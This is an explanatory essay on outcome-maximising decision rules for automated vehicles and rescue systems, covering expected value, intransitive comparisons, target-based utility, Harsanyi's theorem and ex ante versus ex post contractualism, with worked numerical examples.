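# Outcome-maximising decision rules for automated systems in moral and safety-critical settings

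## What an outcome-maximising rule tells a machine to do

An outcome-maximising rule selects the action or policy with the best total results by some stated measure. Moral philosophers and economists have long used such rules to judge people's choices, laws and public spending. Engineers and public bodies now also build them, or something close to them, into automated systems. Such rules help to plan the paths of automated vehicles and rank patients for donor organs, and a related test helps officials judge whether a fleet of driverless cars is safe enough to put on the road, so in each case a formula affects who comes to harm.

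Before a machine can follow an outcome-maximising rule, people must specify which actions it may choose between, what could result from each, how likely those results are, and how to score them. These choices supply much of the rule's moral content.

### The parts of an automated decision

A vehicle's path planner has all of these parts, and *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes them in unusual detail. The actions are candidate trajectories, which the software generates from the car's present position. It scores them, carries out the one with the lowest cost, and starts again at the next time step.

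The possible results that matter most are collisions. The planner grades a collision's harm to each person from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). The grade comes from a statistical model that the authors fitted to American crash records, and it depends on the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle that is hit. Property damage, age and gender do not count. The authors declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

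A neural network predicts the most likely path for each of the other road users, with a spread of possible positions around it. The software uses that spread to calculate the chance of a collision, then multiplies the chance by the harm to get the risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision with harm 0.5 has a risk of 0.0005, the same as a one-in-two-thousand chance of the greatest possible harm.

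The objective function is the formula that combines all this into one score per trajectory. In this planner it adds up penalties for risk, slow progress and discomfort, such as hard braking. (Minimising a penalty is equivalent to maximising a value with the sign reversed.) The main term in the risk penalty is the average risk over all road users nearby. Further terms penalise unequal risks and the worst harm that a trajectory could cause, and a discount lowers the weight of road users who are responsible for the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weights in their simulations but did not propose those weights for real roads. They think that all road users should help set the weights used there.

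The planner combines maximisation with a maximum acceptable risk. It can choose a trajectory above that limit only when no trajectory below it exists, however much time the riskier one would save. Overtaking a cyclist in a narrow gap might score well overall but still be excluded if it exceeds the limit, because the car can stay behind the bicycle. When no valid trajectory remains, the software ignores progress and comfort and minimises the risk cost alone.

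The general form is simpler than the planner. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write it as follows. Let p(c | a) be the probability that consequences c follow from action a, and let v(c) be their value. For each action, multiply the value of each possible consequence by its probability and add up:

expected value of a = Σ p(c | a) · v(c)

The machine then takes the action for which this sum is largest. The same formula can also be applied to policies instead of single actions. A policy assigns actions to situations in advance, and its value is the value of everything that follows from applying it repeatedly. One system can involve both kinds of choice. Engineers choose a policy when they set the weights and the risk limit, and the car then chooses actions under that policy, perhaps several times a second.

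Simulations in which little else changes show how much an automated car's behaviour depends on its objective function. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) define risk as expected collision severity and let it differ between the two parties to a possible crash, since a collision between a car and a bicycle endangers the cyclist more than the car's passengers. They gave one planner three objectives. The egoistic objective counts only the risk to the automated car, the altruistic one counts only the risk to everybody else, and the collective one takes the mean of the two. At one T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle under the egoistic objective, but stopped and let the vehicle pass under the other two.

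Across 683 simulated scenarios, the collective objective lowered the risk per other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent relative to the egoistic one, and raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic objective produced the highest total risk because it shifted so much onto the car. It is safer to infer that the objective affects how the car drives than to rely on the exact percentages, because the other vehicles did not react to the automated car and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about its movements.

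*Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) splits a choice into a map from actions to outcomes and a selection rule that works on the map. "Take the maximum" is a special type of selection rule because the outcomes it counts as good depend only on which outcomes are within reach, not on how each one comes about. In the paper's example, a person can earn large sums in several ways, some of them illicit, and a pure maximiser of money takes the largest sum regardless. The usual repair is to include the method in the description of the outcome, so that "money by fraud" becomes a different and worse result than "money by work". The planner's discount for responsible road users is a repair of this kind because it adds people's conduct to a score that would otherwise contain only risks. Side constraints instead remove certain actions from the list before the maximising begins.

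### A standard of rightness and a procedure for deciding

The moral theory behind such rules is consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. Its best-known form is the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* separates into distinct claims. These include the claims that the right act is the one with the best consequences, not merely good ones; that the value of the consequences as a whole is a function of the values of their parts; that the total matters, not the average; that everyone's benefit counts equally; and that only pleasure is good. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others.

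An outcome-maximising rule for a machine needs only a way to score outcomes and an instruction to maximise the score. The score might be lives, years of life, or money. It might even be the number of goats in Texas, which the encyclopedia uses in its example of an absurd theory that still looks only at consequences. So an argument for maximising in general does not by itself support any particular objective function.

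Most consequentialists offer a standard of rightness, meaning a condition that an act must satisfy to be right, and people need not use that standard as a procedure for making decisions. This is their reply to the long-standing objection to utilitarianism that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act for every person for all time. For example, the standard for a good investment is its total return, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund and not trying to pick winners. If trying to calculate the consequences would lead to worse results, then trying is wrong by the consequentialist standard itself.

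A path planner does carry out the multiplication and addition, so its procedure resembles the standard far more closely than a human driver's thinking does. But it adds up only a small part of the consequences. Card and Smith stress that their formula includes all consequences, without limit of time, whereas the driving examples that Tolksdorf and colleagues present cover only the next two seconds. Speed also doesn't correct errors in the inputs, so if the harm model is wrong, the software still reaches the wrong answer.

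A designer who accepts the consequentialist standard has reason to ask whether a simpler rule, such as a fixed speed limit or a ban on overtaking on bends, would lead to better results than the full calculation. Conversely, an engineer who installs a maximising procedure need not be a consequentialist, and may have chosen it only because the vehicle drives well with it.

The standard can also judge an act by either its actual or its expected consequences. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly, if judged by the actual consequences, but rightly if judged by those she could expect. A machine can't know the actual consequences when it chooses, so any procedure it follows must use expected ones. Investigators after a crash know what happened, and can easily switch to judging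 the choice by its actual consequences without noticing.

### Three meanings of "the best outcomes most often"

In ordinary speech, people often argue for a maximising system by saying that it gives the best outcomes most often. "Best outcomes most often" has at least three meanings, and a system can choose a different action under each.

A hypothetical rescue system can choose among three actions whose results are independent. Action A saves 2 people for certain. Action B saves 3 people with probability 0.6 and otherwise nobody. Action C saves 10 people with probability 0.3 and otherwise nobody.

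| Action | Success frequency (at least one person saved) | Pairwise wins | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | beats C 0.70 to 0.30, loses to B | 2.0 |
| B | 0.60 | beats A 0.60 to 0.40 and C 0.42 to 0.30 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.30 | loses to both | 3.0 |

Success frequency is the share of cases in which an action produces a result counted as good. If saving at least one person counts as good, A is the clear choice. C would still score 0.30 if it saved ten thousand people, because success frequency does not depend on how good the successes are or how severe the failures are. The scores do depend heavily on the threshold for a good result. If at least three people must be saved, A never succeeds and B scores highest. If at least four must be saved, only C can succeed.

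Pairwise win frequency is the share of cases in which one action turns out better than a given alternative. B beats A whenever B works, which is 60 per cent of the time. B beats C when B works and C fails, which has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. C beats B whenever C works, which has probability 0.30, and in the remaining 28 per cent of cases both fail and they tie. B therefore wins more often than it loses against each alternative, although it has the lowest expected number saved of the three. This is possible because win frequency ignores the size of each win or loss. B saves one more life than A when it works and two fewer when it fails, so its average margin over A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, which is the difference between their expected values.

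Expected value is the sum of each result multiplied by its probability, so it reflects both severity and margins. C has the highest expected value, at 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. This measure ignores the spread of results: an action that always saved exactly three people would have the same expected value as C, which saves nobody seven times out of ten. Ranking options by expected value alone is therefore risk neutral. Whether a rescue service should be risk neutral about lives is debatable, but one common argument for it is that good and bad luck tend to even out in the long run.

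The English phrase allows all three readings. A claim that a system "gives the best outcome in most cases" may be true on one reading and false on the other two, so anyone who relies on it has to ask how its author counted.

### Comparisons that run in a circle

Another, more serious defect of pairwise winning is that there may not be an option that defeats every rival, as B does in the rescue example.

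The standard demonstration uses four dice that the statistician Bradley Efron devised in the 1960s. *Intransitive Machines*, a paper of 2018, *Intransitive Machines* (2018), lists their faces:

- blue: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- yellow: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- red: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- green: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Each of the four dice loses to one of the others with probability 2/3. Blue beats yellow whenever blue shows a 4, which has probability 2/3. Yellow beats red whenever red shows a 2, which also has probability 2/3. Red always beats green when red shows a 6 (probability 1/3) and beats it half the time when red shows a 2 (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), for a total of 2/3. Green beats blue when green shows a 5 (1/2) or when green shows a 1 and blue shows a 0 (1/6), for a total of 2/3.

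Now suppose each of the four dice represents a rescue plan, and the number rolled is how many lives the plan saves. No plan beats every other plan more often than not, so a machine told to choose such a plan would have nothing to choose. A machine that compared plans two at a time and always switched to the winner would keep switching forever, or stop wherever its programmer had told it to stop, in which case the order of comparison would determine who gets rescued. A machine that maximised expected value would choose red, which saves 3.33 lives on average, compared with 3 for yellow and green and 2.67 for blue.

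The effect can be large, and it does not depend on unequal averages. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) reports that four independent quantities can form a cycle in which each beats the next with a probability of two-thirds, the highest that all four comparisons can reach together. Such cycles have been in the mathematical literature since a 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła. Three dice can form a weaker cycle, with probabilities of at least 5/9, according to *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (2020). *Meta-intransitive Systems of Independent Random Variables and Fractals* (2024) mentions a version of Efron's dice in which all four have the same average. With those dice, the plans have equal expected value, but the pairwise comparisons still form a cycle.

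### Aiming at an uncertain target

However, two results from decision theory give the frequency reading a form that isn't circular and doesn't depend on a single arbitrary cutoff between success and failure.

Both start from the idea of a target. Let X be the result of an action, and let T be a level that the result ought to reach. If T is a known number, the chance of reaching it is a success frequency of the kind in the table. Suppose instead that T is itself uncertain, with a distribution function F, so that F(x) is the probability that the target is no higher than x. If the target is independent of the action's result, then

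P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) · P(T ≤ x) = Σ P(X = x) · F(x) = E[F(X)].

The left-hand side is the frequency with which the action meets the target. The right-hand side is an expected value with F(x) in place of x. Economists call a function used this way a utility function, because it measures how much a result is worth rather than how large it is. Maximising the chance of reaching an independent random target is therefore the same as maximising expected utility, with F as the utility function.

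Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, show that the translation also works in reverse. If a utility function never falls as results improve, has no sudden jumps and has a highest and a lowest value, then rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 makes it the distribution function of some random target. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the result to Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, the usual foundation for expected utility when the probabilities are a person's own estimates. If an agent satisfies those axioms, nobody could tell from its choices whether it was maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

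In the rescue example, if the target is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, then F(2) = 0.2, F(3) = 0.3 and F(10) = 1. Action A meets the target with probability 0.20, B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and C with probability 0.30. These probabilities are the expected values from the table divided by ten, so C still ranks first. Maximising the chance of meeting an evenly spread target is therefore equivalent to being risk neutral.

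Giving more weight to low targets can change the verdict. If there is a probability w that saving one person is enough, and the rest of the probability stays evenly spread, A meets the target with probability 0.2 + 0.8w. C's probability stays at 0.30, so A is more likely than C to meet the target once w exceeds one-eighth. In standard terms, the utility function is now concave, at least over these results, and the rescue service is risk averse. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe such a chooser as having a pessimistic benchmark, meaning that the worst outcomes are the most likely standard of comparison.

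This means that "the best outcomes most often" can be a coherent instruction, one that allows for severity and margins to whatever degree F provides. The dice form a circle because the benchmark changes with each comparison. Blue has to reach yellow's roll when it plays yellow, and green has to reach blue's roll when it plays blue. If all the options are compared against a single independent benchmark, each gets one number, so ranking them by that number cannot produce a circle.

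The equivalence holds only when the result and the target are independent, and some natural targets don't meet this condition. For example, an automated car might be given the target "Do at least as well as a careful human driver would have done here". Fog makes things worse for both the car and the imagined human, so the result and the target are correlated. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) treats ranking acts by their chance of beating a benchmark as the general procedure, and expected utility as the special case in which act and benchmark are independent. When they are not independent, Bordley and LiCalzi suggest setting a separate target for each state of the world, such as one for fog and one for clear weather, and weighting the chance of success in each state by that state's probability.

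The abstract of *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* states a further limit, that a utility function over several attributes cannot always be expressed as a target, and advises caution in the multiattribute case. A planner that trades risk against progress and comfort is weighing several attributes.

The larger gap is that the mathematics does not determine where the target comes from. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it may be the uncertain value of walking away from the whole choice, a threshold of ruin that the chooser knows only roughly, or the kind of prize that someone in the chooser's position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these interpretations fully convinces them. All three were meant for a person gambling with their own money. In a public rescue service, the engineer who draws the curve F decides how much better it is to save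 three people than two, even if nobody asked them to.

### Adding over occasions and adding over people

The expected number of people saved contains two additions. One runs over the different ways in which things may turn out, each weighted by its probability. If the system acts many times, this amounts to an average over occasions. The other runs over people, and it happened silently when "saves 10 people" became the number 10. Written out, with w_i(c) for how well person i fares under consequences c, the total is

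V(a) = Σ_i Σ_c p(c | a) · w_i(c).

If the sum over occasions and the sum over people are both plain sums, their order does not affect the result, which may be why they are so often treated as one operation. The path planner does both, multiplying probability by harm as part of the sum over occasions and averaging the risks of all road users as part of the sum over people.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consequentialists add up goods within each person's life but refuse to add them across people. They hesitate because a person's gain on Tuesday can make up for their own loss on Monday, while a stranger's gain does not. Card and Smith point out a related problem with adding across people: any formula that reduces many people's welfare to one number will give the same score to very different distributions.

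The old utilitarian slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is ambiguous in a similar way to "most often". It combines two aims that can conflict, because an act can benefit most people and still reduce total happiness if the minority loses more than the majority gains.

The target result also does not extend from chances to people without further choices. Bordley and LiCalzi distinguish a group whose members share one target, and disagree only about how high it is, from a group in which each member has a separate target. Members who share a target can average their estimates of it, much as forecasters do. Members with separate targets need a principle of fairness, and Bordley and LiCalzi first try maximising the chance that everyone's target is met. Suppose that one option gives two people independent chances of 0.9 and 0.3 of reaching their targets, and that another gives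 each of them an independent chance of 0.55. The unequal option has the higher average chance, 0.60 against 0.55, but the equal option gives a higher chance that both succeed, 0.30 against 0.27.

The same choice arises when an automated car positions itself in its lane. Suppose one path puts a cyclist at a risk of 0.0006 and the car's passenger at 0.0001, and another puts each of them at 0.0004. The average risk is 0.00035 on the first path and 0.0004 on the second, so a planner that minimised average risk alone would take the first, which is worse for the cyclist. If the same cyclist meets such cars on the same road every morning, her larger share of the risk adds up instead of evening out.

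## The arguments for maximising

Defenders of outcome-maximising rules for machines rely mainly on three arguments. The first is based on the total result of a long run of similar decisions. The second starts from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who derived a sum of people's utilities from conditions on rational choice. The third is based on what people would accept before they know how an accident would affect them.

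### The long run

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether machines should be risk neutral. In her example, an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team would certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it would have a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody. A risk-neutral centre would choose Accident 2 because the expected number of lives saved is higher, 1.5 against 1. Thoma expects that many people, with time to deliberate, would choose Accident 1 to make sure of saving somebody, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. She then lowers the chance of saving three people at Accident 2 to 34 per cent. The risk-neutral centre would still choose Accident 2, because the expected number saved is 1.02, even though the team would save nobody about two times in three.

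Her other case involves a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway. A pedestrian is stumbling at the side of the road ahead, and a car with two passengers is coming up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks that many people would stay, to rule out killing two people. This judgement is less secure than the one about the rescue centre, because staying makes it three times as likely that somebody dies, and a driver who cared most about nobody dying would therefore change lanes.

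Designers can make a machine cautious by giving it a utility function that counts the second and third lives saved for less than the first. Thoma's cases exclude this approach. If every life matters equally, the objective function should rise by the same amount with each life saved, and a machine that maximises its expected value then can't rank the certain rescue first. Thoma calls caution in such cases "pure" risk aversion, because it doesn't come from valuing the later lives less. Some decision theorists, including Lara Buchak, have built theories that allow it. Designers of AI systems usually rule it out without argument, since they aim to maximise the expected value of whatever objective function they have written.

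The long-run argument defends that practice:

1. A designer settles how a system will act on many occasions at once.
2. If a choice recurs often enough and the results are independent, the option with the higher expected value will almost certainly produce the better total.
3. Someone who settles many choices at once should prefer the option that will almost certainly produce the better total.
4. The designer should therefore make the system maximise expected value on each occasion.

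Premise 2 follows from arithmetic. Suppose the gamble saves d more lives per rescue, on average, than the certain option, and its result has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of s. After n independent rescues, the gamble will have saved n × d more lives on average, with a standard deviation of s × √n, so its average lead grows faster than the spread.

| Independent rescues | Always Accident 1 | Accident 2 at 50%: average saved (standard deviation) | Chance of beating Accident 1 | Accident 2 at 34%: average saved (standard deviation) | Chance of beating Accident 1 |
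|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 (1.5) | 50% | 1.02 (1.4) | 34% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 (15) | over 99.9% | 102 (14) | 54% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 (150) | practically certain | 10,200 (142) | 92% |

With enough repetition, the option with the higher expected value therefore becomes more likely than the other to come out ahead. When the expected values are close, this takes a very large number of repetitions. After a hundred rescues, the 34 per cent gamble is barely more likely than not to be ahead. It would take about 27,000 rescues to make its lead 99 per cent certain, and few rescue services will face the same choice that often.

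Thoma imagines 100,000 independent occasions on which a self-driving car must either stay in its lane or change lanes. Always staying would kill 300 people on average, and always changing would kill 200. The chance that changing kills more than 250 is about 0.7 per cent, and the chance that staying kills fewer than 250 is about 0.14 per cent (Thoma gives a slightly lower figure). She concludes that a designer who still programmed the cars to stay would be unreasonably risk averse.

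All these figures depend on the results of the rescues being independent. If the results were instead perfectly correlated, all 10,000 rescues at Accident 2 would succeed or all would fail. At 50 per cent, the gamble would save either 30,000 people or nobody. At 34 per cent, it would have a 66 per cent chance of saving nobody. The averages would still be 15,000 and 10,200, but the gamble would be no more likely to beat the certain option over 10,000 rescues than in a single rescue.

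A slight correlation between rescues can have much of the same effect. If each pair of rescues has a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the 34 per cent gamble's total over 10,000 rescues rises from 142 to about 1,430. Its average lead is only 200, so its chance of being ahead falls from 92 to roughly 56 per cent. More rescues would barely raise that chance, because the standard deviation now grows almost as fast as the lead. The 50 per cent gamble is still very likely to be ahead, with an average lead of 5,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,500.

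Copies of one program share its mistakes, so their results are likely to be correlated. They could, for example, share an error in their probability estimates. If the true chance at Accident 2 is one in three rather than 34 per cent, the gamble has no advantage in expected value, and an error of less than one percentage point will have affected every decision.

### Whose long run?

Thoma's own doubts concern premise 1. A machine that is not a moral agent decides on some human's behalf, and it is often unclear whose. She calls this the moral proxy problem. The machine might stand in for the individual who would otherwise have faced the choice, such as the driver or the human rescue coordinator, or for someone who controls many such choices, such as a designer or a regulator.

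A human coordinator may face a choice like the one between the two accidents only once in her career, so she cannot rely on outcomes averaging out over many such choices. If the software is her proxy, it should follow her considered judgement, including her caution. The designer of a thousand such systems can rely on that averaging, so if the software is the designer's proxy, it should be risk neutral. Giving the software a risk-neutral objective function therefore resolves the moral proxy problem by treating the software as the designer's proxy, whether or not the designer has considered the question.

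The economist Paul Samuelson argued that someone who refuses a single favourable gamble can't easily justify accepting a long series of them. Suppose a coordinator would choose the certain rescue over the gamble no matter how many lives her team had already saved. She would then choose it on the hundredth occasion and, knowing this, on the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. If she maximises expected utility, she must therefore refuse the whole package of a hundred gambles. Yet most people who would refuse one gamble would accept the package. Thoma replies that nobody in her cases makes both choices, because the coordinator faces one rescue and the designer faces the package, and that each of them can be reasonable.

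She sees drawbacks either way. If cars stand in for their owners, people who disagree reasonably about risk can each have a car that reflects their own attitude, perhaps through a personal setting. It also seems fairer to hold owners responsible for choices they would have endorsed. But cautious cars will almost certainly kill more people in total, and regulators would have to let that happen. If cars stand in for designers or regulators, fewer people die in total, but companies and governments gain control over decisions individuals used to make, and owners must live with the results of choices they would have rejected even after reflection.

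The two sides also cannot settle the matter by coordinating, as drivers might by agreeing on a driving style that prevents traffic jams. In these examples, one car's choice does not change the risks other cars face, so a cautious owner gains nothing in her own case from making every car risk neutral. Thoma does not think it is obvious which perspective is right and suggests that the answer may depend on the context.

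The designer's perspective seems more natural for a public rescue service, because the service is already accountable for its total results. The choice is less clear for a privately owned car. In both cases, though, the people most at risk may be those waiting for rescue or walking beside the road, rather than the owners or designers, and the long-run argument does not cover their perspective.

### Harsanyi's theorem

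Harsanyi's argument does start with the people affected, and it doesn't need repetition. It concerns a fixed group of people and a range of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The premises, in a common modern form, are these:

1. Each person's preferences among prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that each person i has a utility function u_i, and prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected value of u_i.
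2. The preferences that guide choices for the group satisfy the same axioms, with a utility function W.
3. If everyone in the group is indifferent between two prospects, the group ranking is indifferent too. If somebody prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the group ranking favours the one that somebody prefers.

It follows that W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

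W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + constant

Each weight can be a positive number. Harsanyi's original version used only the indifference part of premise 3, which leaves open whether the weights are positive. The premises alone do not make the weights equal. Equal weights also require a common scale for comparing different people's utilities and a requirement to treat everybody alike on that scale.

A small example shows where the sum comes from. In one outcome Ann has a utility of 1 and Bob has 0, and in another the utilities are reversed. A coin toss between these outcomes gives each of them an expected utility of one half. In a third outcome, each has one half for certain. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between this outcome and the coin toss, so by premise 3 the group must be indifferent as well. By premise 2, the group's value for the coin toss lies exactly halfway between its values for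 the two unequal outcomes. The equal outcome must therefore have that halfway value too, with nothing added for equality. The same reasoning applies to every mixture of outcomes, and only a weighted sum satisfies the premises in every case.

The theorem's premises restrict what a designer can include. The trajectory planner of Geisslinger and colleagues has a penalty for unequal risks, which premise 2 rules out because it requires the value of a gamble to be the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. A designer who wants such a penalty has to reject the premise. Some philosophers and economists do reject it, for example because tossing a coin for a scarce good seems fairer than giving it directly to one person.

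Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, made the more basic objection that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism even if all its premises are true. Utilitarians add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. The premises require Harsanyi's functions u_i to represent people's preferences among prospects, but not to measure amounts of welfare.

Suppose welfare can be measured, and Ann and Bob are each cautious about their own, so each maximises the expected square root of their welfare. Plan A gives Ann 100 units and Bob none. Plan B gives each of them 36. Total welfare is 100 under plan A and 72 under plan B, so a utilitarian chooses plan A. With equal weights, the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is √100 + √0 = 10 for plan A and √36 + √36 = 12 for plan B, so it favours plan B. Both people satisfy the axioms and the group ranking respects their unanimous preferences, yet the group does not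 maximise total welfare.

Weymark added that the sum may have no ethical meaning. The cube of W ranks outcomes in the same order as W, but it is not a sum of individual utilities. The additive version is convenient because the group can take its expected value, but this does not show that the group's good is a sum of separate amounts of good.

Harsanyi's defenders can reply that people's choices under risk do reveal amounts of welfare. If Ann is indifferent between getting one outcome for sure and an even chance of a better or a worse one, they say, the sure outcome must be exactly halfway between the other two in how good it is for her. This reply depends on an assumption about what utility is. Of the two main options, Thoma distinguishes what she calls the formal interpretation, on which utility is whatever number represents a person's consistent preferences, from the substantive interpretation,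 on which it measures value itself.

Each interpretation weakens a different part of the argument. On the formal interpretation, premise 1 is fairly modest, since people can be as cautious as they like about their own welfare, but the conclusion is not about welfare. The substantive interpretation makes the conclusion about welfare, but premise 1 then requires everybody to be risk neutral about how well their own life goes. Anyone who shares Thoma's view that pure risk aversion can be reasonable will reject that requirement.

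The harm scores that the trajectory planner adds up come from crash records, not from people's choices between risks. It is an open question whether a person would accept an even chance of the greatest harm to avoid a certain harm of 0.5. Unless the scores match such choices, the theorem does not support adding them, even if the designer accepts all its premises.

### Acceptance in advance

Suppose an automated car must hit either a group of five people or one person alone, and before the crash each of the six is equally likely to be in any position. Each person's risk of death is 5/6 if the car's policy is to hit the larger group and 1/6 if its policy is to minimise casualties. Each of them wants to live, so each has reason to accept the casualty-minimising policy. On this argument, the designer can justify a policy to anyone whose interests it served when it was chosen, even if that person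 is later killed.

Few designers would propose aiming for the larger group, so comparing against a risk of 5/6 overstates the benefit of maximising. A more plausible alternative is a car that never swerves. If the five are as likely to be in its path as the one, that policy gives each person a risk of 1/2. Maximising reduces this to 1/6, which is still a large benefit.

When people are equally likely to occupy every position, each person's expected welfare is the average welfare of all the positions. The policy with the best total is then also the best for each individual. The same reasoning applies to the four people in Thoma's rescue centre example, one at Accident 1 and three at Accident 2. Somebody who doesn't know which of the four she will be has a 25 per cent chance of survival if the team goes to Accident 1. If it goes to Accident 2, her chance is 37.5 per cent when the rescue there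 has a 50 per cent chance of success, and 25.5 per cent when it has a 34 per cent chance. She therefore has reason to prefer that the team goes to Accident 2, even if the choice arises only once.

But people often know something about their positions. Let q be a person's chance of being the one who is alone. She dies with probability q under the casualty-minimising policy and 1 − q under the policy of hitting the larger group, so the casualty-minimising policy is safer for her only if q is less than 1/2. The same condition applies when the casualty-minimising policy is compared with never swerving, because if the five are again as likely to be in the car's path as the one, her risk from a car that never swerves is 1/2 whatever her position.

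Suppose that one of the six usually walks alone and has a q of 0.6, while the other five usually travel together and have a q of 0.08 each. Casualty minimisation cuts the risk to each of the five from 0.5 to 0.08 but raises the lone walker's from 0.5 to 0.6. As before, one person dies instead of an average of three, but the walker no longer has a self-interested reason to accept the policy. At the extreme, someone who knows that she will be the one has a q of 1 and would be asked to agree to her own death.

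A defender of maximising may reply that people should choose as though they did not know their positions. This restores the equal chances, but the argument then depends on what a person would have accepted if she had known less, and the designer must explain why that should bind her now. Even if the policy is in her interest, it does not follow that she consented to it.

### Prospects or outcomes

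Contractualist philosophers, who mostly reject adding up different people's gains and losses, have studied this argument most closely. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is right if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people can object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally. The right choice is generally the option for which the strongest complaint from any one person is weakest. Contractualists disagree about whether a complaint should reflect a person's prospects or what finally happens to somebody.

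In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains the disagreement with an example from Johann Frick, the main defender of the view that prospects are what count. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child an independent 99.9 per cent chance of full protection and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

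Under ex post contractualism, the strongest complaint against the risky vaccine belongs to a child who dies. It outweighs the complaint of any child with a paralysed leg, so everyone should get the paralysing vaccine. Under ex ante contractualism, each child's complaint against the risky vaccine is weighted by the small chance that the child will die, so everyone should get the risky one. Frick supports this by considering a single child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for her. A guardian who cared only about her would choose it, and the same holds for every other child.

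A maximiser would also choose the risky vaccine, but Frick's argument for it doesn't add one person's welfare to another's. Maximisers and ex ante contractualists disagree when people's prospects conflict. In another of Frick's examples, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, who will otherwise die, or spend the money on making the mine safer, which would cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners from 3 to 1 per cent. The safety work would save two lives on average. But no other miner's complaint about a 2-percentage-point difference in risk is as strong as Jones's complaint about certain death, so ex ante contractualists would rescue Jones.

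If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, but Jones would still have the strongest complaint. Frick thinks this goes too far and that, beyond some number of miners, other moral principles must take precedence. Ex ante contractualism therefore supports maximising where a policy improves everyone's prospects, and can oppose it where the policy would worsen someone's.

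Critics of ex ante contractualism think that it already permits too much. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavier glass. He will shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but leave those hostages permanently disfigured. Rüger values life with the disfigurement at 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists spare that person. If the boxes are opaque and each hostage is equally likely to be in the weak one, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the person in the weak box is killed and 9.52 if that person is spared. Ex ante contractualists must then let the villain kill one person to prevent 25 lesser injuries.

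On Rüger's figures, death counts as a loss of 10 and disfigurement as a loss of 0.5, so killing one hostage improves everybody's prospects once there are more than 20 others. A utilitarian would allow the killing at the same point. Rüger objects that this brings back the kind of adding up losses across people that contractualists had set out to avoid, and he can't see why painting the boxes black should change what is right.

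Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes a similar objection from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hidden mine will seriously injure one of 100 farm labourers. Only you can remove it, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia, which is one-tenth as bad as the injury. Ex ante contractualists let you stay in bed, because each labourer has only a 1 per cent chance of being injured and so has a complaint one-tenth as strong as yours. Reibetanz Moreau thinks that you should go, because you know that somebody will be injured, and not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount the injury. A maximiser would also go.

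Ex post contractualism has the opposite weakness. If the possibility of one death always outweighs any number of lesser harms, the theory may rule out aviation, bridge building and routine vaccination, all of which will kill somebody. Suikkanen suggests a compromise in which people's complaints are based on outcomes, but the risks they have had to live under also count as burdens.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, asks what kind of uncertainty can weaken a complaint. In a case he takes from Michael Otsuka, a government can avert a disaster only by causing Bob Johnson to lose a leg or by releasing dust over 40 million Californians. The dust would kill exactly one of them, a person with a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who this person is, but they are certain to die if the government releases the dust. Steuwer thinks this person's complaint counts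 in full. In a variant, a giant roulette wheel selects the victim at random. Before it spins, no particular Californian is certain to die, so Steuwer discounts each one's complaint and allows the government to spare Johnson's leg. Otsuka would protect the Californians in both cases.

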